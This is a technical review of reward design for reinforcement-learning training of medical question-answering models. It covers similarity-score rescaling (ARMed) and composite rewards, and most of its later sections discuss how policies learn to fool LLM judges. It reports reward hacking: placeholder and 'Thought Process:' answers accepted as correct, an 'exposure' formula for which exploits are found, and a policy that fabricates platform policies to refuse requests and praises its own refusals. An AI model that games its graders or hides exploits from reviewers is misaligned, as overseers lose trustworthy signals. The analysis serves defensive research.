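The mixture doesn't fix the wrong-side example. With the reference "left lower lobe", the overlap terms add 0.47 for the wrong answer, "right lower lobe", and 0.41 for the correct one, "lower lobe of the left lung". The correct answer would come out ahead only if its BERTScore were more than 0.19 higher, which is a very large gap because BERTScore values usually lie close together.

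### Why the scores cluster, and when it matters

*Adaptive Reinforcement for Open-ended Medical Reasoning via Semantic-Guided Reward Collapse Mitigation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARMed, a training method designed to address this problem. Its results on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, show how differently the measures behave. The model is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model, and scores are out of 100.

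| | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3 | 8.2 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| After ARMed training | 63.6 | 65.0 | 98.5 | 95.8 |

Training raised BLEU-1 by 58 points and BERTScore by less than 12. The untrained model had a BERTScore of 86.9 and a BLEU-1 of 5.3, but neither number is the percentage of its answers that were correct. BLEU-1 drops as a correct answer gets wordier, so a 20-word sentence that contains the correct one-word answer scores only 5 out of 100.

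Vector-based scores are often close together for several reasons. BERT-type models tend to place their vectors in a narrow region, so even unrelated words can have fairly high cosine similarities. BERTScore then takes the best match for each token, which raises the score further. Right and wrong answers to the same question also usually share a topic.

Liu and colleagues use *reward collapse* to mean the clustering of scores that ARMed addresses. Other researchers use the phrase for a separate problem, in which different combinations of rewards receive the same advantage, so "score clustering" is a clearer name for what ARMed addresses.

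Closely clustered scores do little harm under GRPO when similarity is the only reward. Four answers with BERTScores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 get the same advantages as the four OpenREAD answers with cosines of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. But a difference of 0.01 may reflect only phrasing or noise, and GRPO amplifies it as much as a real difference in quality.

The picture changes when developers add other terms. ARMed's paper splits the advantage of answer i into

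A_i = Σ_k γ_k · (σ_k/σ) · z_k,i,

where γ_k is the weight of term k, σ_k is that term's standard deviation within the group, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and z_k,i is the term's own normalised score for the answer. So a term's real influence depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. If word overlap and similarity both have a weight of 0.4, but their standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.03, overlap has ten times the influence.

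Liu and colleagues measured each term's share of the advantage during training by multiplying γ_k·σ_k/σ by the term's correlation with the total reward. The shares add up to 1. With ordinary similarity scores, the similarity term's share gradually fell to about 0.2, and word overlap supplied most of the rest. The format term's share dropped almost to zero, as expected once nearly every output has the right format. With ARMed's rescaled scores, the overlap and similarity shares stayed comparable. Keeping them comparable is an improvement only if similarity ranks answers better than overlap does.

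### ARMed's moving threshold

ARMed's reward weights word overlap (the average of BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1) at 0.4, similarity at 0.4 and format at 0.2. The similarity term is 20% BERTScore and 80% cosine similarity, computed with two language models trained on biomedical text. ARMed stretches each of these scores around a threshold T that changes during training, then adds them.

The software keeps a record of up to 2,000 past scores. It leaves out any score at or below 0.8 times the current threshold, so very poor answers don't drag the threshold down. The target is the median of the record. At each update, T moves towards the target by at most 0.01, and it can't rise above 0.995. A new score r then becomes

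r̂ = (r − T)/(1 − T), limited to the range from −1 to 1,

and finally

r′ = 0.5·[1 + tanh(α·r̂)], with α = 5 above the threshold and 2 below it.

The tanh function draws an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. With T at 0.95, it has this effect:

| Original score | r̂ | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 0.97 | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 |
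| 0.94 | −0.2 | 0.31 |
| 0.93 | −0.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 or less | −1 | 0.02 |

The gap between 0.94 and 0.96 grows from 0.02 to 0.57, while the gap between 0.97 and 0.99 almost disappears. In the training data, the average BERTScore reward fell from 0.986 to 0.648 and its spread rose from 0.029 to 0.104. For cosine, the average fell from 0.903 to 0.514 and the spread rose from 0.045 to 0.112. The paper calls these spreads variances, but they are probably standard deviations, because scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.986 can't have a variance above 0.014.

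ARMed's curve never reverses the order of two scores, so if BERTScore wrongly scores "renal vein" above "kidney artery", ARMed can keep or widen the gap but can't correct the order.

The threshold also follows the policy's recent scores instead of a fixed standard of correctness. Early in training, a wrong answer can pass because it is closer to the reference than most recent answers. Later, a correct answer can fail because it is further from the reference than most recent answers. Nearly half of ARMed's training questions (12,372 of 26,366) call for yes, no or another short category, where an exact match is easy. If most of the recorded scores are exact matches, the median is 1 and the threshold rises to its limit of 0.995. The similarity reward would then be close to an exact-match test, and a correct paraphrase with a score of 0.97 would earn only 0.02.

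### What ARMed's results support

Besides the new reward, the full method includes further training. After a first round of reinforcement learning, the model writes out reasoning for selected questions, trains on that reasoning by supervised fine-tuning, and then goes through reinforcement learning again. The in-domain average below covers the test questions of three collections used in training (PathVQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD). The out-of-domain average covers VQA-Med, PMC-VQA and MedXpertQA. The reward for "Plain GRPO" uses word overlap, unscaled similarity and format. The averages for the two partial versions come from the paper's scores for each collection.

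| Training of the 3B model | In-domain average | Out-of-domain average | PMC-VQA accuracy | MedXpertQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 31.4 | 45.7 | 11.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.4 | 41.1 | 46.8 | 18.4 |
| Plain GRPO | 77.9 | 42.0 | 48.1 | 20.7 |
| Rescaled similarity, no reasoning stage | 79.1 | 41.6 | 47.3 | 20.9 |
| Unscaled similarity, with reasoning stage | 81.4 | 42.3 | 48.1 | 21.0 |
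| Full ARMed | 82.4 | 43.2 | 48.8 | 22.3 |

ARMed beats plain GRPO by 4.5 points in-domain, but most of that gain comes from the extra reasoning stage. Rescaling the similarity scores adds 1.2 points without that stage and 1.0 with it. Out of domain, rescaling alone slightly lowers the average. The experiments don't include a run with unscaled scores and a larger weight on similarity, which would be the obvious way to restore its influence.

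The in-domain figures have a more basic weakness because they average the same measures used in the training reward (BLEU-1, ROUGE-1, BERTScore and cosine similarity), with the same two biomedical models computing the last two. A policy that learned the references' phrasing without learning any medicine would improve on this test. This may also explain why supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the reference answers, beats plain GRPO here. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics don't fully capture correctness or clinical reasoning. MedCCO's test of open answers has the same problem, since it combines BLEU-1, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore.

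PMC-VQA and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice tests, so their accuracy doesn't depend on any similarity measure. ARMed leads plain GRPO by 0.7 points on PMC-VQA and 1.6 on MedXpertQA. Each test has 2,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about one point. MedXpertQA's image questions have five options, so a score of 22.3% is little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

The strongest evidence for rescaling comes from a comparison on messier data. Questions in these collections are often vaguer than their answers. For example, "How was the image taken?" in SLAKE can have the answer "CT" or "axial", and a similarity reward penalizes whichever one the reference doesn't give. The MedCCO and ARMed teams therefore rewrote open questions to match their answers. When the ARMed team skipped this step, PMC-VQA accuracy fell from the untrained model's 45.7% to 39.6% with plain GRPO,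 but rose to 46.7% with the rescaled reward. Rescaling may therefore protect the policy when many reference answers are a poor guide, although the comparison has only one result for each reward.

Rewriting a question can also give away part of the answer. One original question asks what the cortical bone forming the outer shell shows, and the reference answer is "Concentric lamellae along with osteocytic lacunae surrounding central blood vessels." The rewritten question asks for a description that covers the lamellae, the osteocytic lacunae and the relationship to blood vessels. It contains five of the ten words in the reference answer, compared with none in the original question. A policy can earn overlap reward by repeating those words. Liu and colleagues rewrote the in-domain test questions as well as the training questions, so the same repetition would also raise test scores.

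### Tests with a different grader

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, used a similar reward but graded the finished models separately. Their answer reward is

0.25·(ROUGE-1 + BLEU-1) + 0.5·BERTScore.

For the test, GPT-5-mini judged each answer right or wrong. On 600 answers, its verdicts matched a medical student's 86.4% of the time.

By this standard, plain GRPO improved four models with seven or eight billion parameters by 1.9 to 2.8 percentage points, averaged over eight sets of open questions. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, went from 17.1% to 20.5% on PathVQA. ARMed's smaller model gained 29 points on PathVQA with plain GRPO when it was tested with the same measures used to train it. The gap shows that a large rise in similarity can't be read as a large rise in correct answers, but it doesn't measure how much the overlap scores inflate progress, because the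 two studies used different models and selections of questions. Even the smaller gains may not come from rewarding similarity, because Jung and colleagues' reward also included GPT-5-mini's marks for the reasoning and a penalty for reasoning of unsuitable length.

For long answers, there is a direct comparison with human ratings. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained general-purpose models on explanations, instructions and other writing tasks, with reference texts of 185 words on average. Separate GRPO runs used ROUGE-L, BERTScore or a general reward model trained on preferences. Another used PrefBERT, a small model that the researchers had trained to predict quality ratings from a reference and an answer. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers rated answers to 150 prompts without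 knowing which model had written them. These are the results for the three-billion-parameter model:

| Training reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

Training on BERTScore left the human rating almost unchanged and lowered GPT-4's. With a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-4's average rating fell from 3.21 to 2.47 with BERTScore and to 2.62 with ROUGE-L. Li and colleagues suspect that the training signal was too weak, since ROUGE-L rose by only 0.05 during training and BERTScore by 0.25. But GRPO normalises a reward that is used on its own, so small differences in score don't fully explain the poor results. More likely, those differences had little to do with quality.

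The model trained with PrefBERT got the highest human ratings, which suggests that a small BERT-type model can be useful if it learns from quality ratings and reads both texts together. The lead is uncertain, though, because the table must contain an error. The model's overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets (3.50, 3.55 and 3.60), which is impossible for an average. Formatting may also have raised its ratings. The model used structured formatting in 81% of its answers, compared with 29% for the untrained model, and raters often remarked that such answers were easier to read. None of this directly tests five-word medical answers, where correctness matters more than style.

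### A fixed cut-off or a graded score?

A graded score helps most at the start of training, when the policy rarely gets an answer fully right. Partial credit still separates a near miss from an irrelevant reply, whereas a cut-off may give every answer in the group zero, so the policy learns nothing. Once several answers are correct, a cut-off such as MediX-R1's works better because it doesn't rank them by how closely they copy the reference, though a correct paraphrase that scores just below the cut-off gets zero. ARMed's curve is a compromise, nearly flat at both ends but graded around the threshold.

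A cut-off that suits one embedding model can be useless with another. With ARMed's embedding model, the untrained policy's average cosine similarity on PathVQA was 0.85, so MediX-R1's cut-off of 0.8 would probably have passed most of the policy's answers, right or wrong.

Jung and colleagues set their cut-off at 0.6, the midpoint between the average rewards of sample answers that an LLM judge had marked correct and incorrect. Answers with rewards at or below this cut-off receive extra penalties for faulty reasoning steps. But a midpoint that is sensible for typical answers can still fail on dangerous ones. For the reference "left lower lobe", the answer "right lower lobe" passes if its BERTScore is above 0.53, which it almost certainly is. For "no pleural effusion", the correct answer "no fluid around the lungs" needs a BERTScore above 0.975 to pass.

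Calibrating a similarity score requires difficult answers as well as typical ones. The difficult ones are wrong answers that differ from the reference by one word and correct answers that share almost none of its words. If the wrong answers score higher than the correct ones, moving the cut-off only changes which mistakes the reward makes. Rescaling the score doesn't help either, because it leaves the answers in the same order.

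## How does a model learn to fool the LLM judge?

MediX-R1's composite reward relies on the judge to reject wrong answers that resemble the reference. But the judge makes mistakes, and training can teach the policy to trigger a rare mistake regularly. In one example from the paper, the reference answer for the largest organ in a picture was "Lung". The policy's answer had the placeholder "[insert your answer here based on the medical reasoning provided above]" in place of an organ name, and the judge, Qwen3-4B, marked it correct.

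Mullappilly and colleagues attribute the error to placeholders, which can confuse a judge comparing the answer with the reference. Perhaps the judge filled in the blank from the reference. With the right tags, this answer receives 0.6625 under MediX-R1's final weights even if it fails the similarity test, the same as the correct paraphrase "Low blood flow or less perfusion". If the other four answers in the group are plainly wrong, its advantage is +2.0. A sentence with a blank would also suit almost any question, so one success can lead the model to use it on others. A minimum length stops a lone dash from receiving the similarity reward, but it doesn't stop this answer. The fault lies in the reward, since GRPO only made a high-reward answer more probable.

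### A judge that accepted empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy came to rely entirely on an exploit of this kind. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was about ten times as large. It received the question, the policy's response and the reference answer, and replied YES or NO. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply despite a small KL penalty. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. 94% of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and the rest were similar openings with no solution. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

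Ordinary tests did not reveal the judge's weakness. On 500 typical model answers, its verdicts agreed with human ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. But such tests use the answers that models usually write, and training had led the policy to write very different ones. When Zhao and colleagues submitted ten contentless strings as answers to questions from five test sets, the same judge accepted them 67% of the time on average, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

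To fix this, the researchers trained a judge on examples of empty answers. They started with 160,000 graded answers that others had published and took 20,000 of the questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each question, and the researchers kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually announces a solution without giving any of it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, added them to the original data and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result. The "worst" column below gives the highest false-positive rate for any one string on any one test set.

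| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on the 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, with the 20,000 fragments added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The graded answers alone produced most of the improvement over the untrained seven-billion-parameter model. Adding the fragments removed most of the remaining errors without making the judge noticeably worse on ordinary answers. However, these tests used a fixed list of strings, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones. The list has nothing like MediX-R1's unfilled template, which is a complete sentence about the right subject.

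A simpler defence is to hide the question from the judge. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge sometimes solves the problem itself and then compares the reference with its own solution instead of the policy's response. Removing the question from the prompt cut the large judge's false-positive rate from 88% to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On a set of general reasoning questions with longer answers, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

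MediX-R1's reward code already withholds the question from the judge. This makes some correct replies hard to grade, but Zhao and colleagues' result suggests that it also makes the judge harder to fool. The protection is incomplete, since the judge that accepted the template for "Lung" hadn't seen the question either.

### Why a policy exploits one weakness and not another

A judge can have a weakness that no policy ever exploits. Rule-based checkers reject some correct mathematics answers, so Huang and colleagues added a language model to recheck only the answers that the rule rejected. With an off-the-shelf model of 1.5 billion parameters as the second checker, a seven-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rule alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to grade better. Among the answers that the rule had rejected,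 it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of its acceptances were right.

Training went worse with the better grader. After about 450 iterations the reward surged, while GPT-4o's marks for the policy's answers fell steeply towards the end of the run. The policy had begun to answer with a single character or long gibberish. Its best checkpoint scored 55.6%, barely more than with the rule alone. In separate tests, the original grader also accepted many answers of this kind, yet the policy trained with it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues guessed that the policy was too weak to discover that such answers would be accepted.

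Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more exact explanation. Training can reinforce a worthless answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such accepted answers in one training step the pattern's *exposure*:

exposure = N · p · FPR.

A pattern's exposure is N × p × FPR, where N is the number of answers sampled in a step (256 in the experiments), p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. If a pattern makes up 2% of the answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1. If the judge always accepts a pattern but the policy writes it once in 10,000 answers, its exposure is about 0.026.

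To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues collected 14 families of worthless answers from earlier studies, including Zhao's and Huang's. They measured each judge's false-positive rate by submitting one fixed string per family as the answer to 471 mathematics problems, with the reference answer visible to the judge. They then sampled 4,000 answers from the policy to measure how often it produced each family. They multiplied the two rates, recorded the result as their prediction, and trained the policy for 300 GRPO steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward. A rule-based checker recorded which answers were actually correct but did not affect the training. The researchers counted a family as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers from that family rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

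The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never writes such answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers fell into any of the 14 families. The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by worthless ones. They made three starting policies and rotated the shares, so each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This breaks any natural link between what the policy tends to write and what the judge tends to accept.

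The 36 main runs used seven judges, and all but three runs started from a policy with planted patterns. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest frequency in only 2.

Six further runs tested the two factors against each other more directly. Each starting policy had two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The policy wrote one of them more often, and the judge accepted the other more often. In all six runs, the pattern that the policy wrote more often won. The table shows one run from each of the three settings, with the patterns labeled by letter.

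| Judge | Pattern | Share of starting answers | Accepted | Exposure | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | first, at step 60 |
| | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | C | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | first, at step 40 |
| | D | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | later, at step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | first, at step 60 |
| | E | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | no |

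Pattern B lost to a competing pattern in one run but won in another with the same judge. The judge accepted pattern B equally often in both runs, but in the second run the policy wrote it more than twice as often, and the judge usually rejected the competing pattern.

The false-positive rate alone is still useful for predicting which patterns policies will exploit at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had higher exposure than an unexploited one 97% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 94% of the time. Exposure has a clearer advantage in predicting which pattern a particular policy will exploit first.

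Exposure also explains much of Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies with both graders from that study, the original and the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned grader accepted the opener "Thought process:" on 61% of the problems, and the original accepted it on 37%. On hard questions, policies exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs and the original in one, even though the fine-tuned grader was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). Fine-tuning may not be the whole cause, because in both studies only the fine-tuned grader's prompt included the question, and Zhao and colleagues had found that including it raises false-positive rates.

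Blocking a known exploit may delay exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern that had won before. Another pattern took its place, and exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Exposure predicts the first exploit but not later ones. Once the winning pattern makes up most of each group, another pattern that the judge accepts even more often can displace it if the policy still occasionally writes that other pattern, as happened with pattern D in the table.

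The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, although they used the most vulnerable judge. Even if a judge had accepted all 19 natural cases, their exposure would have been below 0.03, while the lowest exposure of any pattern that a policy exploited in the main runs was 1.92. The study therefore explains which weakness a policy ends up exploiting when it already writes several kinds of worthless answer, but not how it comes to write one.

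Policies can learn to fool the judge without a planted exploit, as they did in MediX-R1, in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run and in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Those policies were mostly larger and trained on other questions. In the collapsed run, the exploit was also close to normal behaviour. Many solutions begin with a phrase such as "Thought process:", so the policy only had to stop early.

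Developers can use exposure as a check before training. Sampling 4,000 answers, about 5% of the number sampled in one of these runs, shows which known patterns the policy already writes. The check can't rule out every way of fooling a judge, because it covers only patterns that somebody has thought of. The figure of 1.92 also comes from one small policy, one batch size and mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

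### Why hard questions magnify an exploit

All 12 exploited runs used hard questions, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The study also included 12 runs on easy questions, which the policy had solved five to seven times out of eight, and none of these led to exploitation. GRPO's normalisation explains much of the difference. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets the advantage

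√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard questions and about 64% of answers to easy ones. Using the standard deviation that divides by seven, the formula gives 1.87 for the hard questions and 0.70 for the easy ones. When most of the policy's real attempts fail, an accepted exploit is often the only success in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

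The judge doesn't accept an exploit every time, and a rejected one gets a negative advantage. Averaged over both outcomes, the advantage of a pattern is roughly

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

so training favours the pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. Take a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time. On hard questions its average advantage is about +1.0. On easy questions it is about −0.06, because a real attempt at the problem is slightly more likely to pass.

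This also explains the only wrong prediction based on exposure in the runs with a blocked pattern. The pattern predicted to win had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge already accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers, so the policy gained almost nothing by using the pattern.

The hard and easy questions also came from different sources, which weakens the comparison. Developers often remove easy questions because a group in which every answer is correct gives the policy no training signal. If the explanation holds, this leaves the questions on which a false acceptance does the most damage.

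### When the judge has no reference answer

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied judges that are given only the question and the proposed solution. Wang trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K. The reward depended on the probability the judge assigned to "Yes" relative to "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. For comparison, other runs used the true labels as the reward. Wang tested the policies on 200 held-out problems, using each policy's most probable answer. The table shows the results for three of the judges.

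| Source of the reward | Policy | Accepted by the judge, start → step 150 | Correct, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| True labels | 0.5B | – | 33% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
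| True labels | 1.5B | – | 61% → 65% |

Acceptance rose in every combination of judge and policy for which Wang recorded it, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. On a larger test of 500 problems, training with true labels raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges caused that policy's lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points with true labels, too little to distinguish from zero. Its flat accuracy under the largest judge may only mean that the training was too short, but that doesn't explain its collapse to 9% under the smallest judge.

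The problem would have been easy to miss in the training logs, because the accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose for a while in 11 of the 12 combinations. Wang examined four of these cases and found that the policies were mostly becoming more consistent. Sampling involves chance, so a policy sometimes produces a worse answer than its most probable one, and training made this happen less often. After 50 steps with the three-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of the 1.5B policy's sampled answers had risen by 23 points, while the accuracy of its most probable answers had changed by 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

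The accepted errors appear in worked solutions that look nothing like an unfilled template. For example, one question asks for the total number of pictures drawn by three children, who draw 5, 8 and 28. The policy's solution derives all three numbers correctly but adds them up to 31 instead of 41, and the seven-billion-parameter judge accepted it. A filter for short or meaningless text would not catch this error.

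Stronger judges reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In the last third of training, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. Wang also tested whether a judge is safe as long as it is much more capable than the policy, and found that a wide gap does not guarantee safety. In a comparison planned in advance, the smaller policy fooled a judge about six times its size 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy fooled a judge about five times its size. With only 12 combinations, however, Wang could not separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's ability.

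A reference answer prevents the error in the pictures example, because a judge that can compare 31 with 41 doesn't have to check the addition. Wang's figures therefore overstate the danger for short factual answers. But the judges in Lyu's and Zhao's experiments had references and still accepted empty answers. A reference also helps less as answers grow longer than it, because the judge can assess the claims it doesn't cover only by how plausible they sound.

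Two of Wang's precautions are worth copying with either kind of judge. The first is to measure accuracy on fresh questions without using the training judge. The second is to repeat the training with true labels on a subset that has them, which shows how much the policy could have learned.

### Do judges that reason resist better?

A natural remedy is to let the judge reason before it gives a verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general instructions with no reference answers. Like Gao and colleagues in their study of over-optimisation, they treated the scores of a large model as the ground truth. The model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores, some directly and others after writing out reasoning modelled on the large judge's own.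 They then trained three policies of four to eight billion parameters, using the smaller judges' scores as the reward.

Policies trained with judges that scored directly showed textbook over-optimisation. Most eventually earned the top mark of 9 from their own judge, while their marks from gpt-oss-120b first rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, nor did a list of grading criteria that the large judge had written for each instruction.

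When models were trained with reasoning judges, their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then fast. This counted as success by the study's own measure, but the best model had learned to refuse requests instead of answering them. In all 100 outputs that the researchers inspected, it claimed that a platform policy forbade the request, made up a policy to fit, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. The researchers rewrote the large judge's prompt several times to target this behavior, but the judge still gave high scores.

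The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, this eight-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second language model is therefore a weak check on a policy that has learned to fool the first, because both may have the same weakness. The same doubt applies to MediX-R1, whose training judge and main benchmark judge are both Qwen3 models. Other language models agree with the benchmark judge, but this is reassuring only if they don't make the same mistakes.

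The study also shows that a judge's accuracy on typical answers is a poor predictor of how it behaves in training. A reasoning judge with four billion parameters and a direct judge with 14 billion agreed about equally well with gpt-oss-120b on such answers, scoring 86 and 88 on a scale where 100 is perfect. But when models were trained against the two judges, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them moved in opposite directions.

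The case for having a judge reason before its verdict is weaker when it has a short reference answer. Zhao and colleagues asked their judges to reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. The average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 67% to 51%, but that of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 13% to 40%. Huang and colleagues argue that a misleading answer can influence the text a judge writes before its verdict. The most robust judges in their tests were two xVerify models, which had been fine-tuned for grading and give a verdict immediately. When a policy was trained with the larger one, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout, and accuracy on AIME problems rose to 21.7% without collapsing late in training.

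These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Assessing an essay takes many steps, but comparing "IV NS" with "intravenous normal saline" takes only one, and extra reasoning mostly adds chances to go wrong. Reasoning also takes more compute. The best reasoning judge in the study by Liu and colleagues wrote an average of 982 tokens per verdict, which would come to about 500 million tokens for the roughly 512,000 outputs in a MediX-R1 run. For short medical answers, the better choice is a small judge that answers directly and has been trained on empty and evasive answers as well as ordinary ones, although no experiment has yet tested one on MediX-R1's data.

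### Should the judge also grade the written reasoning?

The judge in EAPO, the system for Chinese patients' questions, grades the reasoning, which MediX-R1 leaves ungraded. With this grading, a lucky guess supported by bad medical reasoning would no longer earn full marks, and doctors could place more trust in explanations that had passed a check.

The stored answer doesn't show how to reach it, so a judge of reasoning is in much the same position as Wang's judges, which were given every step of the solution and still accepted a wrong sum. Reasoning is also far longer than the answer, which leaves more room for text that raises the judge's score without improving the medical content, such as the self-praise that gpt-oss-120b rewarded.

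People read a model's reasoning partly to find out whether it is exploiting the reward, and grading that reasoning also changes what they see. Med-RLVR, for example, penalised answers stated before the reasoning, which changed the wording of the shortcut but did not remove it. A model trained this way may be harder to supervise than one whose reasoning nobody grades, because its reasoning no longer contains the obvious warning.

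MediX-R1's reasoning was not graded during training, but five doctors who reviewed a sample rated it acceptable 92.4% of the time. They found flawed reasoning behind a correct answer in fewer than 5% of cases. Their agreement with one another was only 63%, and they could judge only whether the reasoning looked sound, not whether the model had relied on it. Still, the result makes grading the reasoning less urgent. It is safer to keep the judge's reward on the answer and have people or a separate model inspect samples of the reasoning, without feeding the verdicts back into training. These inspections can reveal a new exploit while the policy is under no pressure to hide it.

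## What happens when several rewards are added into one number?

The weights in a composite reward are meant to set how much each term matters, but GRPO's rescaling within each group can override them. When the judge gives every answer in a group the same verdict, a term that makes up a few per cent of the reward can determine which answer training reinforces.

### How a term worth 4.5% can take over a group

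As in ARMed's formula, a term's influence is its weight multiplied by its standard deviation in the group. If a share p of the answers scores 1 on a 0/1 term, the term's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). For five answers, this is 0.49 when two pass, 0.40 when one or four pass, and 0 when all or none pass. The table applies Mullappilly and colleagues' weights for MediX-R1 to two invented groups of five answers.

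| Term | Weight | Passes in a mixed group | Influence | Passes in an all-wrong group | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.5175 | 2 | 0.254 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity | 0.3375 | 2 | 0.165 | 0 | 0 |
| Format | 0.10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Image type | 0.045 | 4 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.018 |

The modality reward has about a fourteenth of the judge's influence in the mixed group, but it is the only term that varies in the all-wrong group. There, the answer with the right image type earns 0.145 and the other four earn 0.10, so the mean is 0.109 and the standard deviation is 0.018. That answer gets an advantage of +2.0 and the others get −0.5, the same as if it had been fully correct and earned 1.00 while the other four each earned 0.145. As with OpenREAD's similarity term, the weight cancels out, so a weight of 0.0045 would give the same advantages.

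Training then makes the wrong diagnosis and the reasoning behind it more probable, along with the correct tag. Over many groups the policy learns the tag, because the tag is right every time while the wrong diagnoses vary. But the update is also very noisy. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of agent training, derives a lower bound on this noise that rises as the spread of rewards in a group shrinks.

Groups in which every answer is wrong are probably not rare. PathVQA supplied 38% of MediX-R1's training questions, and the finished eight-billion-parameter model answers only 45.5% of PathVQA's test questions correctly. DAPO, one of the GRPO variants the team tried, filters out groups in which every answer earns the same reward. If that filter uses the total reward, a single correct tag is enough to keep an all-wrong group in training.

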